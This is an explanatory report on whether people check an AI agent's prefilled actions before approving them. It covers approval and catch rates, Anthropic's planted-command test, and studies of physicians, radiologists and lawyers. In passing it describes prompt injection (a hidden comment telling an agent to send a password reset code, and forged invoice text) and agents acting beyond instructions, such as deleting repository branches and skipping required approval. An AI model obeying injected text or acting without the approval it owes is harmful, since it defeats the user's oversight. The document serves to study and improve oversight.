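# Prefilled actions as human oversight of AI agents: do people check before they approve?

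## What is a prefilled action, and what is the final click for?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search a mailbox, fill in a web form or run commands on a computer. Many agents do all the preparation for a task and leave the last step to a person. A *prefilled action* is a complete action that an agent has prepared but not carried out, such as a drafted email, a completed form or a payment ready to submit. The *final click* is the person's approval, which sends, submits or executes the action.

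Nearly all agent products keep a person involved in some way. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, 14 let users write rules for it, and all 21 did at least one of these. Developers tend to present the approval step as what keeps the user in charge. The French company Mistral writes of its agent in *Safety and approvals*, "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." But people can approve actions without reading them, and the more often they do, the less useful the final click is as oversight.

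### One invoice, from request to click

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice and let the supplier know. The agent opens the invoice and finds the amount, due date and bank account. It drafts an email to the supplier and attaches a payment slip. It then fills in the payee, account number, amount and date for a transfer in the firm's accounting software, and waits for the owner's approval. Commercial agents already do this kind of work. The examples in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* include reconciling invoices, updating accounting records and preparing a booking for the user's approval.

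In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, the surrounding software pauses the agent when it tries to use a tool that needs consent. The software then sends the user a request containing the tool's name, the proposed arguments (here the payee, account, amount and date) and a rationale. The request doesn't include the invoice, so an owner who reads it carefully learns what the agent is about to do but still has to open the invoice to check whether the agent read it correctly.

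A *permission prompt* is a smaller request to approve one step, such as running a command, while the agent is still working. The owner might get one before the agent first opens the accounting site. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to "refactor the authentication module" can make a coding agent send dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and call to another program, until users become "OK-button machines". Each prompt shows only part of the job, often with no finished result to judge it against. In OpenAI's cloud browser, permission to visit a site does not replace confirmation of a payment there.

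*Plan approval* comes earlier, when the user approves what the agent intends to do before it starts. Open WebUI, an interface for working with language models, has a plan mode that removes the agent's tools for making changes. The agent researches, writes a plan, and begins work only once the user approves. A plan for the invoice job might read "pay the supplier and send a note". The owner can sensibly accept or refuse that, but the plan may not include an account number yet, so the owner would have no chance to catch a wrong one. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its taxonomy, built from nine existing agents and interviews with eight practitioners, lists permission to proceed in high-impact situations separately from reviewing and editing a plan.

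A permission prompt and a final click can appear in the same dialog, and the distinction matters less to the reviewer than whether the screen shows the whole action. Even when it does, approving each action separately can miss harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines actions that are acceptable individually but harmful together. For example, a reviewer might see nothing wrong with an agent's request to copy payroll figures into a file called "summary", or with its request an hour later to attach that file to an email to a supplier.

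### Three jobs for one click

Developers load three jobs onto the final click: catching errors, giving consent and fixing who is responsible.

To catch an error, the owner has to compare the staged transfer with something else, perhaps the invoice or last month's payment, and notice that the account number has changed. Consent requires only that somebody with authority over the firm's money agree to the payment. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* sets a strict consent rule for asset trades and similar transactions. Each one needs its own explicit confirmation, and a saved app permission does not count as standing permission to trade. The rule ensures that a person approved each trade, but not that they read it first.

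If a supplier complains about a transfer, the firm will need a record of who approved it to establish who is responsible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists attribution and review as separate items in its documentation for people who let Claude use their personal accounts in a shared work channel. Claude records its actions under the user's name. The user can review every result before it posts, or only those flagged by a check for sensitive content. With the second setting, colleagues can see work done in the user's name before the user does.

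Now suppose the invoice is forged and the account belongs to a thief. The owner glances at the transfer, recognises the supplier's name, finds the amount plausible, and clicks. The click authorises the payment and logs the owner's name and the time, which establishes consent and responsibility but doesn't stop the theft. The owner may even be worse off than if no click had been required, because the record now shows that they approved the payment.

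Approving an action without knowing what it does is arguably not real consent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addresses this concern by aiming to make consent "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Ceremonial consent is still useful, because it stops an agent from spending money that nobody meant to spend and gives an attentive person a chance to intervene. It becomes a problem when a firm or developer counts it as error-checking.

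### What an approval rate can and cannot show

These terms help measure how well reviewers catch errors. The *approval rate* is the share of all requests, good or bad, that people approve. The *catch rate* is the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops or corrects. A *false rejection* is when a reviewer refuses an action that was fine. *Rubber-stamping* means approving without examining the content enough to notice a fault.

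Imagine five reviewers who each receive 100 prefilled actions. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Bad actions | Bad, refused | Bad, corrected and then approved | False rejections | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97% | 0% |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 30% |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 85% | 100% |

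Reviewers A, B and C all have a 97% approval rate, although A makes no mistakes, B is useless, and C lets seven bad actions through. The rate shows that each refused three actions out of 100, but not how many of those three were bad or how many bad actions came in. D corrects a wrong amount before sending the payment, but looks like the worst rubber-stamper of all in the approval log. E has a lower approval rate than A only because E needlessly refuses 12 actions, which adds no safety.

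Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to company figures reported in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026). This rate alone does not prove that users are approving without checking, since a very careful user with a very reliable agent could produce it too. Interpreting it requires knowing how many of the proposed actions were bad. If ten in a hundred were bad and nobody edits before approving, three refusals can catch at most three of them, or 30%. Finding the number of bad actions means auditing actions afterwards or planting errors, which is far more work than counting clicks.

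### Why a reviewer might miss the fault

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. For example, the owner has last month's payment open in another window, with a different account number, but trusts the prefilled transfer anyway. This can happen on the first request. *Habituation*, by contrast, is a decline in attention to a repeated stimulus, so the owner looks at the fortieth approval card more briefly than the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

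*Verification cost* is the time and effort needed to find out whether a prefilled action is right. A person can check the date in a meeting invitation at a glance, but checking a reconciled ledger could take as long as reconciling it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how far they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. The effect of tiredness seems unlikely to be limited to people who work with software.

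Some faults come from adversaries who use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a user who asks for a restaurant that suits their calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. In the invoice example, white text in the document could supply the thief's account number.

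*Binding* is the guarantee that the system executes exactly what it showed the reviewer. Without it, careful reading would not protect the user, because the agent could swap the attachment or change the amount after the click. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* lists binding the review to the exact action as one of its design principles. For financial transactions, OpenAI also tells users to check the provider's own receipt, because an approval does not establish that the transaction went through.

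### How current products ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and tries out five commercial agents. Twelve of the proposals reduce what users have to specify, and five of those twelve predict the rules from context with no explicit input. Only three have the user judge actions as they come up. None of the 21 fully combines low effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that produces the same result every time.

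Commercial agents rely much more on the final click. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which controlled a remote browser) and OpenAI's Codex. They used fresh accounts, gave the chatbots a Gmail account made for the study, and asked for an email to be drafted and sent. They repeated the task under each permission setting, then revoked access to see whether the revocation held. Four of the five agents stopped to ask the user at least some of the time. The study covered a handful of tasks on closed products that change monthly, so it shows what the interfaces did that spring but little about how often they did it. But it directly concerns prefilled actions, unlike much of the evidence from coding agents.

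ChatGPT's agent mode was the exception. It had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it accessed Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed approval to do so. At about that time, OpenAI was promising that agent mode would ask users to confirm high-impact actions, but it may not have counted opening a mailbox as one. OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work, launched on July 9. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser is supposed to ask before bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

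In the walkthrough, ChatGPT's chat mode was at the other extreme. It asked before every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. The rules have since loosened, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes four levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", though the most permissive is available only for some apps and accounts. When ChatGPT does ask, it may show a card naming the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny it, allow it once or, in some cases, allow such actions from then on. Codex has changed less. It still works freely inside its own workspace and asks before going beyond it, and automatic review of those requests is still off unless users turn it on.

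In the oddest result, Claude created a Gmail draft without asking, even though drafting was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm by itself, and a person still had to press send, because Claude's Gmail connector could not send email until August, when 9to5Google reported the change. But users who had asked to approve each draft did not get to, and could prevent this only by turning off the tool.

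Claude can now send, reply to and forward emails. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it asks first by default, except in Auto mode, where an automated check decides whether to involve the user and "can miss risky actions". A lapse like the one in June would matter much more if it extended to sending, but nobody has shown that it did. Anthropic has also begun merging Cowork into the main Claude product, and its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* uses the slogan "You keep the final say".

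The person running an agent does not always decide whether it asks for a final click. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, agents ask before every change to a connected app by default, but whoever builds the agent can set some apps to "Never ask", and colleagues who run it then get no approval requests for those apps.

Other agents draft but never send. Claude's Gmail connector worked this way before August, and Anthropic still lets an organisation block the sending tool while leaving search and summaries on. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, has an "assist" level at which the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. With such agents, the user makes the final click in their own mail program or editor instead of on an approval card. They can change the draft there before sending it, and binding takes almost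 no extra work because the user sends the message directly from the window that shows it. ChatGPT's cloud browser can also leave the final click to the user, though not by design, when a website does not support the last step of a transaction and the user has to finish by hand.

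## How often do people stop a bad agent action?

The easiest way to measure a catch rate is to plant bad actions and count how many of them people stop. In the largest test of this kind on an AI agent, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic reported the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026), which explained why Claude Code would no longer ask most subscribers for routine approvals by default.

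### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study, answering permission prompts as they worked. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

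Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved and 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Sampling error could plausibly shift this rate by about two percentage points either way. Most of the commands can't have been hard to recognise as bad, since a machine reviewer blocked 89% of them.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the figures don't quite prove it. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start or had different tasks. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers were in the late group.

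It also hasn't published how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's hard to know how many of the 143 had seen the danger. People also refuse prompts for other reasons, such as wanting to ask a question first. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, most of them presumably harmless. If the testers were similar, after 50 prompts they were refusing a clearly dangerous command barely more often than they would have refused a harmless one.

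### Would people do better on their own work?

The testers had little to lose, because a destructive command would have affected only a test environment. They also had no past experience with the project to help them judge which files mattered. Both facts probably lowered the catch rate, and a developer working on their own code might do better.

How much better is unclear. Anthropic also used a model to grade real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. So people also fail to stop some seriously harmful actions in their own work. The 6.3% can't be converted into a catch rate, because it covers only flagged sessions and nobody counted the harmful actions that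 users refused.

The testers knew about the evaluation, which probably pushed the result the other way. People tend to take more care when they think someone is watching, so 13.6% would be too high for everyday use. But paid testers may also assume that nothing can go wrong in an artificial environment, or care mainly about finishing the coding task that the study appears to be about, and either of these would lower the figure.

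The swap may have made detection easier as well. A command inserted from outside is likely to look out of place, whereas real harmful actions often arise from the task itself. In an earlier post, Anthropic describes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository because it had misread an instruction. The company notes that overeager actions can be hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving. On the other hand, one bad prompt in a whole session is rare, and people are worse at spotting rare faults.

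It's unclear whether people would do better or worse with emails and forms. Many people can't read a shell command fluently, while almost anyone can read an email, so the study may understate how often they would catch a rude sentence or a wrong date. But the text of a dangerous command usually shows the danger, whereas nothing in the payment itself shows that the invoice was forged. The catch rate for faults like that could well be lower than 13.6%.

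Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low human catch rate supported the product change it was defending. It has not released the list of commands, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they looked. The testers' skills are uncertain too. The text of the post calls them "professional testers", but Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He asks for more independent confirmation, but mainly of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

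For these reasons, we can't assume the 13.6% catch rate applies to other agents and tasks. The finding that people approve most such commands is more reliable, because it would hold even if the true catch rate were three times as high.

That finding describes what people typically do, and a careful reviewer could do much better. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

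### Approving commands, rejecting plans

In its August post, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. It had put the figure at 93% in March. If the company counted the same way both times, the refusal rate fell by more than half in under five months. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have paid less attention.

Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. In addition, 62% of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of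 interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

When an action runs without a prompt, nobody can catch it beforehand, and it isn't counted in the approval rate. The refusal rate fell even though settings that skip the prompt remove routine commands and impatient users from the count, which one might expect to raise it.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for commands, which Anthropic presents as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but the figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists two answers that approve the plan and a third, "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. A user who finds nothing wrong but prefers a different approach or has just thought of another requirement will choose that last answer. Someone who sends a plan back twice and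 accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three, perhaps without finding a mistake.

Some of the 61% of plans that users approved may have been faulty, but as with the 97%, nobody has counted the bad cases. Users can also correct a plan in a text editor before Claude proceeds, and those corrections presumably count as approvals.

Even so, the contrast between 3% and 39% suggests that people who click through commands are willing to push back on a plan. A plan is usually in plain language and concerns what the user wants, and a drafted email often has the same advantages. But a queue of forty drafted emails is also repetitive, like permission prompts.

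### Finished work with a hidden fault

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people had to decide whether an agent's finished code was ready to hand over. That decision is closer to the final click than a permission prompt is.

The 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks that participants had to pass before moving on, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the file.

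Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, a catch rate of 39%. The rate varied greatly from defect to defect, but participants' confidence hardly changed.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
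| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

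Most people caught the billing defect, perhaps because everyone knows what a refund should do to a bill. A study that planted only that defect would have reported a catch rate of 75%, compared with 8% for a study that planted only the class-time defect. Results based on Anthropic's unpublished list of commands call for the same caution, since they may also depend on which commands were chosen.

In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained in the code, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better indicator of whether they had resolved a defect. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough, on average, on the one they resolved.

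Few of the misses were plain rubber-stamping. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked more than the study required. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant. In another four cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

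In the billing task, a sensible check could miss the defect. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have found nothing wrong, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To expose the defect, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the total wasn't zero. Similarly, the owner of the firm might carefully check the invoice's arithmetic and due date but never look at the account number.

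Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have helped those who missed the defect. But successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% against about 43%, which fits with reading and thinking, though a log of clicks and keystrokes would show that time as inactivity.

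Beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that 50 practising analysts followed an agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time, though both options were defensible, so there was no error to catch.

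Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at silent defects that came after the agent had visibly failed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct solution came in between. If this holds up, people check carefully right after a mistake, but a single good result is enough to make them less careful again. The final click would then be a weak check on a reliable agent, because reviewers see almost nothing but good results.

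But the 9% comes from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. One catch may be missing from the count, because the paper's overall catch rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 catches, while the two groups add up to 13. The catch rate for silent defects that came before a visible failure was 39%, so over the whole experiment a failure made no measurable difference. The paper calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

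The overall catch rate of 39% may be higher or lower than in everyday review. Some conditions may have made participants unusually alert: they wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze, and two thirds of the work they received was faulty, far more than most users would tolerate. They also saw their results after the first three tasks, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback, so the 28% may be the better guide to how an unwarned person reviews an agent's work. But the study could also understate how much people catch, because the exercises were short and had nothing at stake, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. Subtle coding errors are also harder to spot than many of the mistakes an agent could make in a meeting invitation.

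### Emails, bookings and forms

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they planted wrong recipients, amounts or form entries in an agent's prefilled actions and counted how many people caught them before the final click. The closest study examined privacy in drafted messages.

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave 300 people in the United States one of six everyday writing tasks, such as answering their mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message first and then read an agent's draft. The researchers had chosen only drafts that revealed something sensitive. The reply to the mother contained confidential company information, and a message to a friend about a job revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants said which version they preferred, or that both looked good, before the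 survey mentioned privacy. They then rated how harmful each disclosure would be.

Forty-eight percent of participants preferred the agent's draft or said that both were good. Participants' own messages revealed, on average, 15.7% of the information that they later rated as harmful. The messages they accepted revealed 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's draft, and 38.4% if only actively preferring the draft counts.

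The remaining 52% kept their own message, but not necessarily because they had noticed the leak. Only 28% of all participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others who rejected it were thinking about tone or wording. Someone who rejects a leaky email because it sounds stiff has prevented the harm by luck, and might well approve the next leaky email if the agent writes it better.

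This is much closer to a prefilled action than a shell command is, but participants were only comparing two texts in a survey about invented people, and they could neither edit the draft nor send anything. Writing their own version first should have made the leaks easier to notice, and people who use an agent to save time will usually skip that step. The harm ratings may reflect some hindsight, because participants gave them after reading whose privacy was at stake. The drafts also came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may leak less often, but that wouldn't make people better at noticing leaks.

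In two smaller studies, people worked with agents that operate a computer or carry out tasks in several steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), person and agent together produced a wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at a third. Many participants looked only at the final result, not at the record of how the agent had reached it. Some checked only when something in the output seemed unlikely. These figures don't give a catch rate, because they leave out any errors that people corrected along the way.

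In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants overlooked an error in five trials (two hotel bookings and three in the cooking game Overcooked). Because the agent kept working after its mistake, they expected it to fix the problem later. That expectation makes some sense in the middle of a task, but after the final click the agent has no more steps in which to correct itself. Neither study measured whether people become more careful at that point.

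*Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at DEF CON 34, the 2026 edition of a large hacker conference, describes a more direct test. Sabri plants several kinds of misbehaviour in an agent's requests, including hidden changes to parameters, one action substituted for another, and summaries that leave out side effects. The study compares ordinary confirmation with two alternatives. In one, people must write down what they expect the agent to do before they can approve it. In the other, the agent generates questions to check the person's understanding, and Sabri also tests whether a compromised agent could exploit those questions. The study records how often people catch bad requests and how often they flag clean ones, so it would supply the false rejection rate missing from Anthropic's experiment.

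So far there are no results to report. Another version of the abstract describes Sabri's pilot in high school computer science classes and notes that the poster is not available online. The description of a related talk mentions a working prototype "based on 100 students" but gives no catch rate either.

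## Do professionals correct the drafts they sign?

The testers and volunteers in the experiments so far had little to lose by approving something bad. A physician who answers a patient, or a lawyer who signs a court filing, has years of training and can be punished for a serious mistake. If expertise and personal liability are enough to make people check, these professionals should usually correct the errors in drafts before signing them.

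### Twenty physicians, four bad drafts

Patients at many American clinics message their doctors through an online portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and a clinician edits and sends it, so the draft is effectively a prefilled action.

Biro and colleagues simulated this step in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a medication name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes,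 to a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

Of the 20 physicians, 35% to 45% sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each draft without correcting the error. A clinic that treated any edit as proof of careful review would be wrong about these physicians.

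Afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 agreed that they were trustworthy. Only one physician had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent at least one with an error.

The two missed emergencies are the most worrying part, because the physicians needed only the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge to notice them, whereas the owner in the invoice example had to look outside the payment screen to find the fraud. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis.

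The study was small, though, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply. Biro and colleagues chose the proportion of bad drafts, 22%, for the experiment, and they suspect that physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine.

### Most drafts go unused

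Records from real clinics seem to contradict this picture of trusting physicians. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. When the system showed them a draft, they started from it only 19.4% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a rate of about 20% at Stanford.

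Clinicians also change much of what they do use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, drafts nearly always needed editing before a clinician could send them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* examined notes that software drafts from a recorded consultation. It found that clinicians often revised names, medication doses and details of tests, which are the kind of corrections oversight is meant to produce.

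Clinicians can use few drafts and still be poor at catching errors because, like the participants in Zhang and colleagues' privacy study, they can reject a draft without noticing what is wrong with it. In New York, clinicians preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians tended to prefer neutral text, and support staff a warmer tone. A draft can be short, readable and warm and still contain a serious error, such as mistaking ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Clinicians who habitually write replies from scratch also reject both good and bad drafts, perhaps without reading them.

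Using a draft also saved little time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, and notes that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so ignoring most of its drafts was a reasonable way to save time.

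Suppose software drafts replies to 1,000 patients and 100 of the drafts are wrong. If clinicians use 19.4% of drafts regardless of quality, they start from about 19 of the wrong ones. At the catch rate in Biro's simulation, they fix about six of those and send 13. If they used every draft, they would send about 67 wrong ones. Low use prevents most of the harm in this example, even though clinicians catch the same share of errors in the drafts they use. Real clinicians may discard wrong drafts more often than right ones, but the New York logs don't record which drafts were wrong.

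This protection could disappear as drafts improve. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft for 58% of messages. When physicians kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its text ended up in the final message. That isn't a problem if the drafts were good, but any error in them had a good chance of staying in the message.

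How often people use a draft also depends on how easy it is to do without it. A physician can type two sentences to a patient instead, but the owner of the firm who discards a staged payment has to fill in the whole transfer by hand. So people will probably use a much larger share of an agent's prefilled actions than New York's clinicians used of their drafts.

Healthcare workers who choose to use AI admit that they don't always check its output. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the output line by line before it went into the record. Nearly two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. People tend to overstate their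 diligence, so the true figure may well be below 70%.

The best result for human review comes from dictation. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the physicians in Biro's simulation achieved. One likely reason is that a reviewer of dictation knows, or can find out, what the speaker said, and a misheard word often looks wrong. An agent's draft has no original to check it against. According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

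### How much does experience help?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology* in May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias at different levels of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, while a fake AI system suggested a category. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The accuracy figures come from this paper, and the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

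| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists disagreed with about one in five of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying them. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group gave the right rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. But even this group, with an average of over 15 years of experience, was wrong more than half the time. Similarly, Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers caught more silent defects than less advanced ones but still missed many.

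These percentages don't apply directly to clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the ratings had no consequences for patients and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce. The frequent errors may have made the radiologists more alert than usual, while the lack of consequences may have made them less alert. The 45.5% is also a rough figure because the very experienced group had only five people.

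The experiment also compared only right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the readers would have performed without AI. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If an agent flags problems in its own drafts, a reviewer might likewise look less closely at everything it leaves unflagged.

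AI can still be a good assistant overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. A person who is poor at catching a system's mistakes can still do better with it than without it if the system is good enough. But then much of the improvement comes from the system, and the person's approval is weaker evidence that any particular result is right.

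Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A senior colleague who signs off a junior's work may therefore be misled by its errors in much the same way.

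Dratsch suggested that people might show less automation bias if they felt accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in the experiment were not accountable for theirs, but lawyers are.

### Invented cases in signed court filings

A lawyer who signs a US federal court filing promises more than someone who simply clicks to approve an action. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it.

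In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, two lawyers opposed an airline's motion with a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 Judge Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases* says the judge faulted the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the fakes afterwards.

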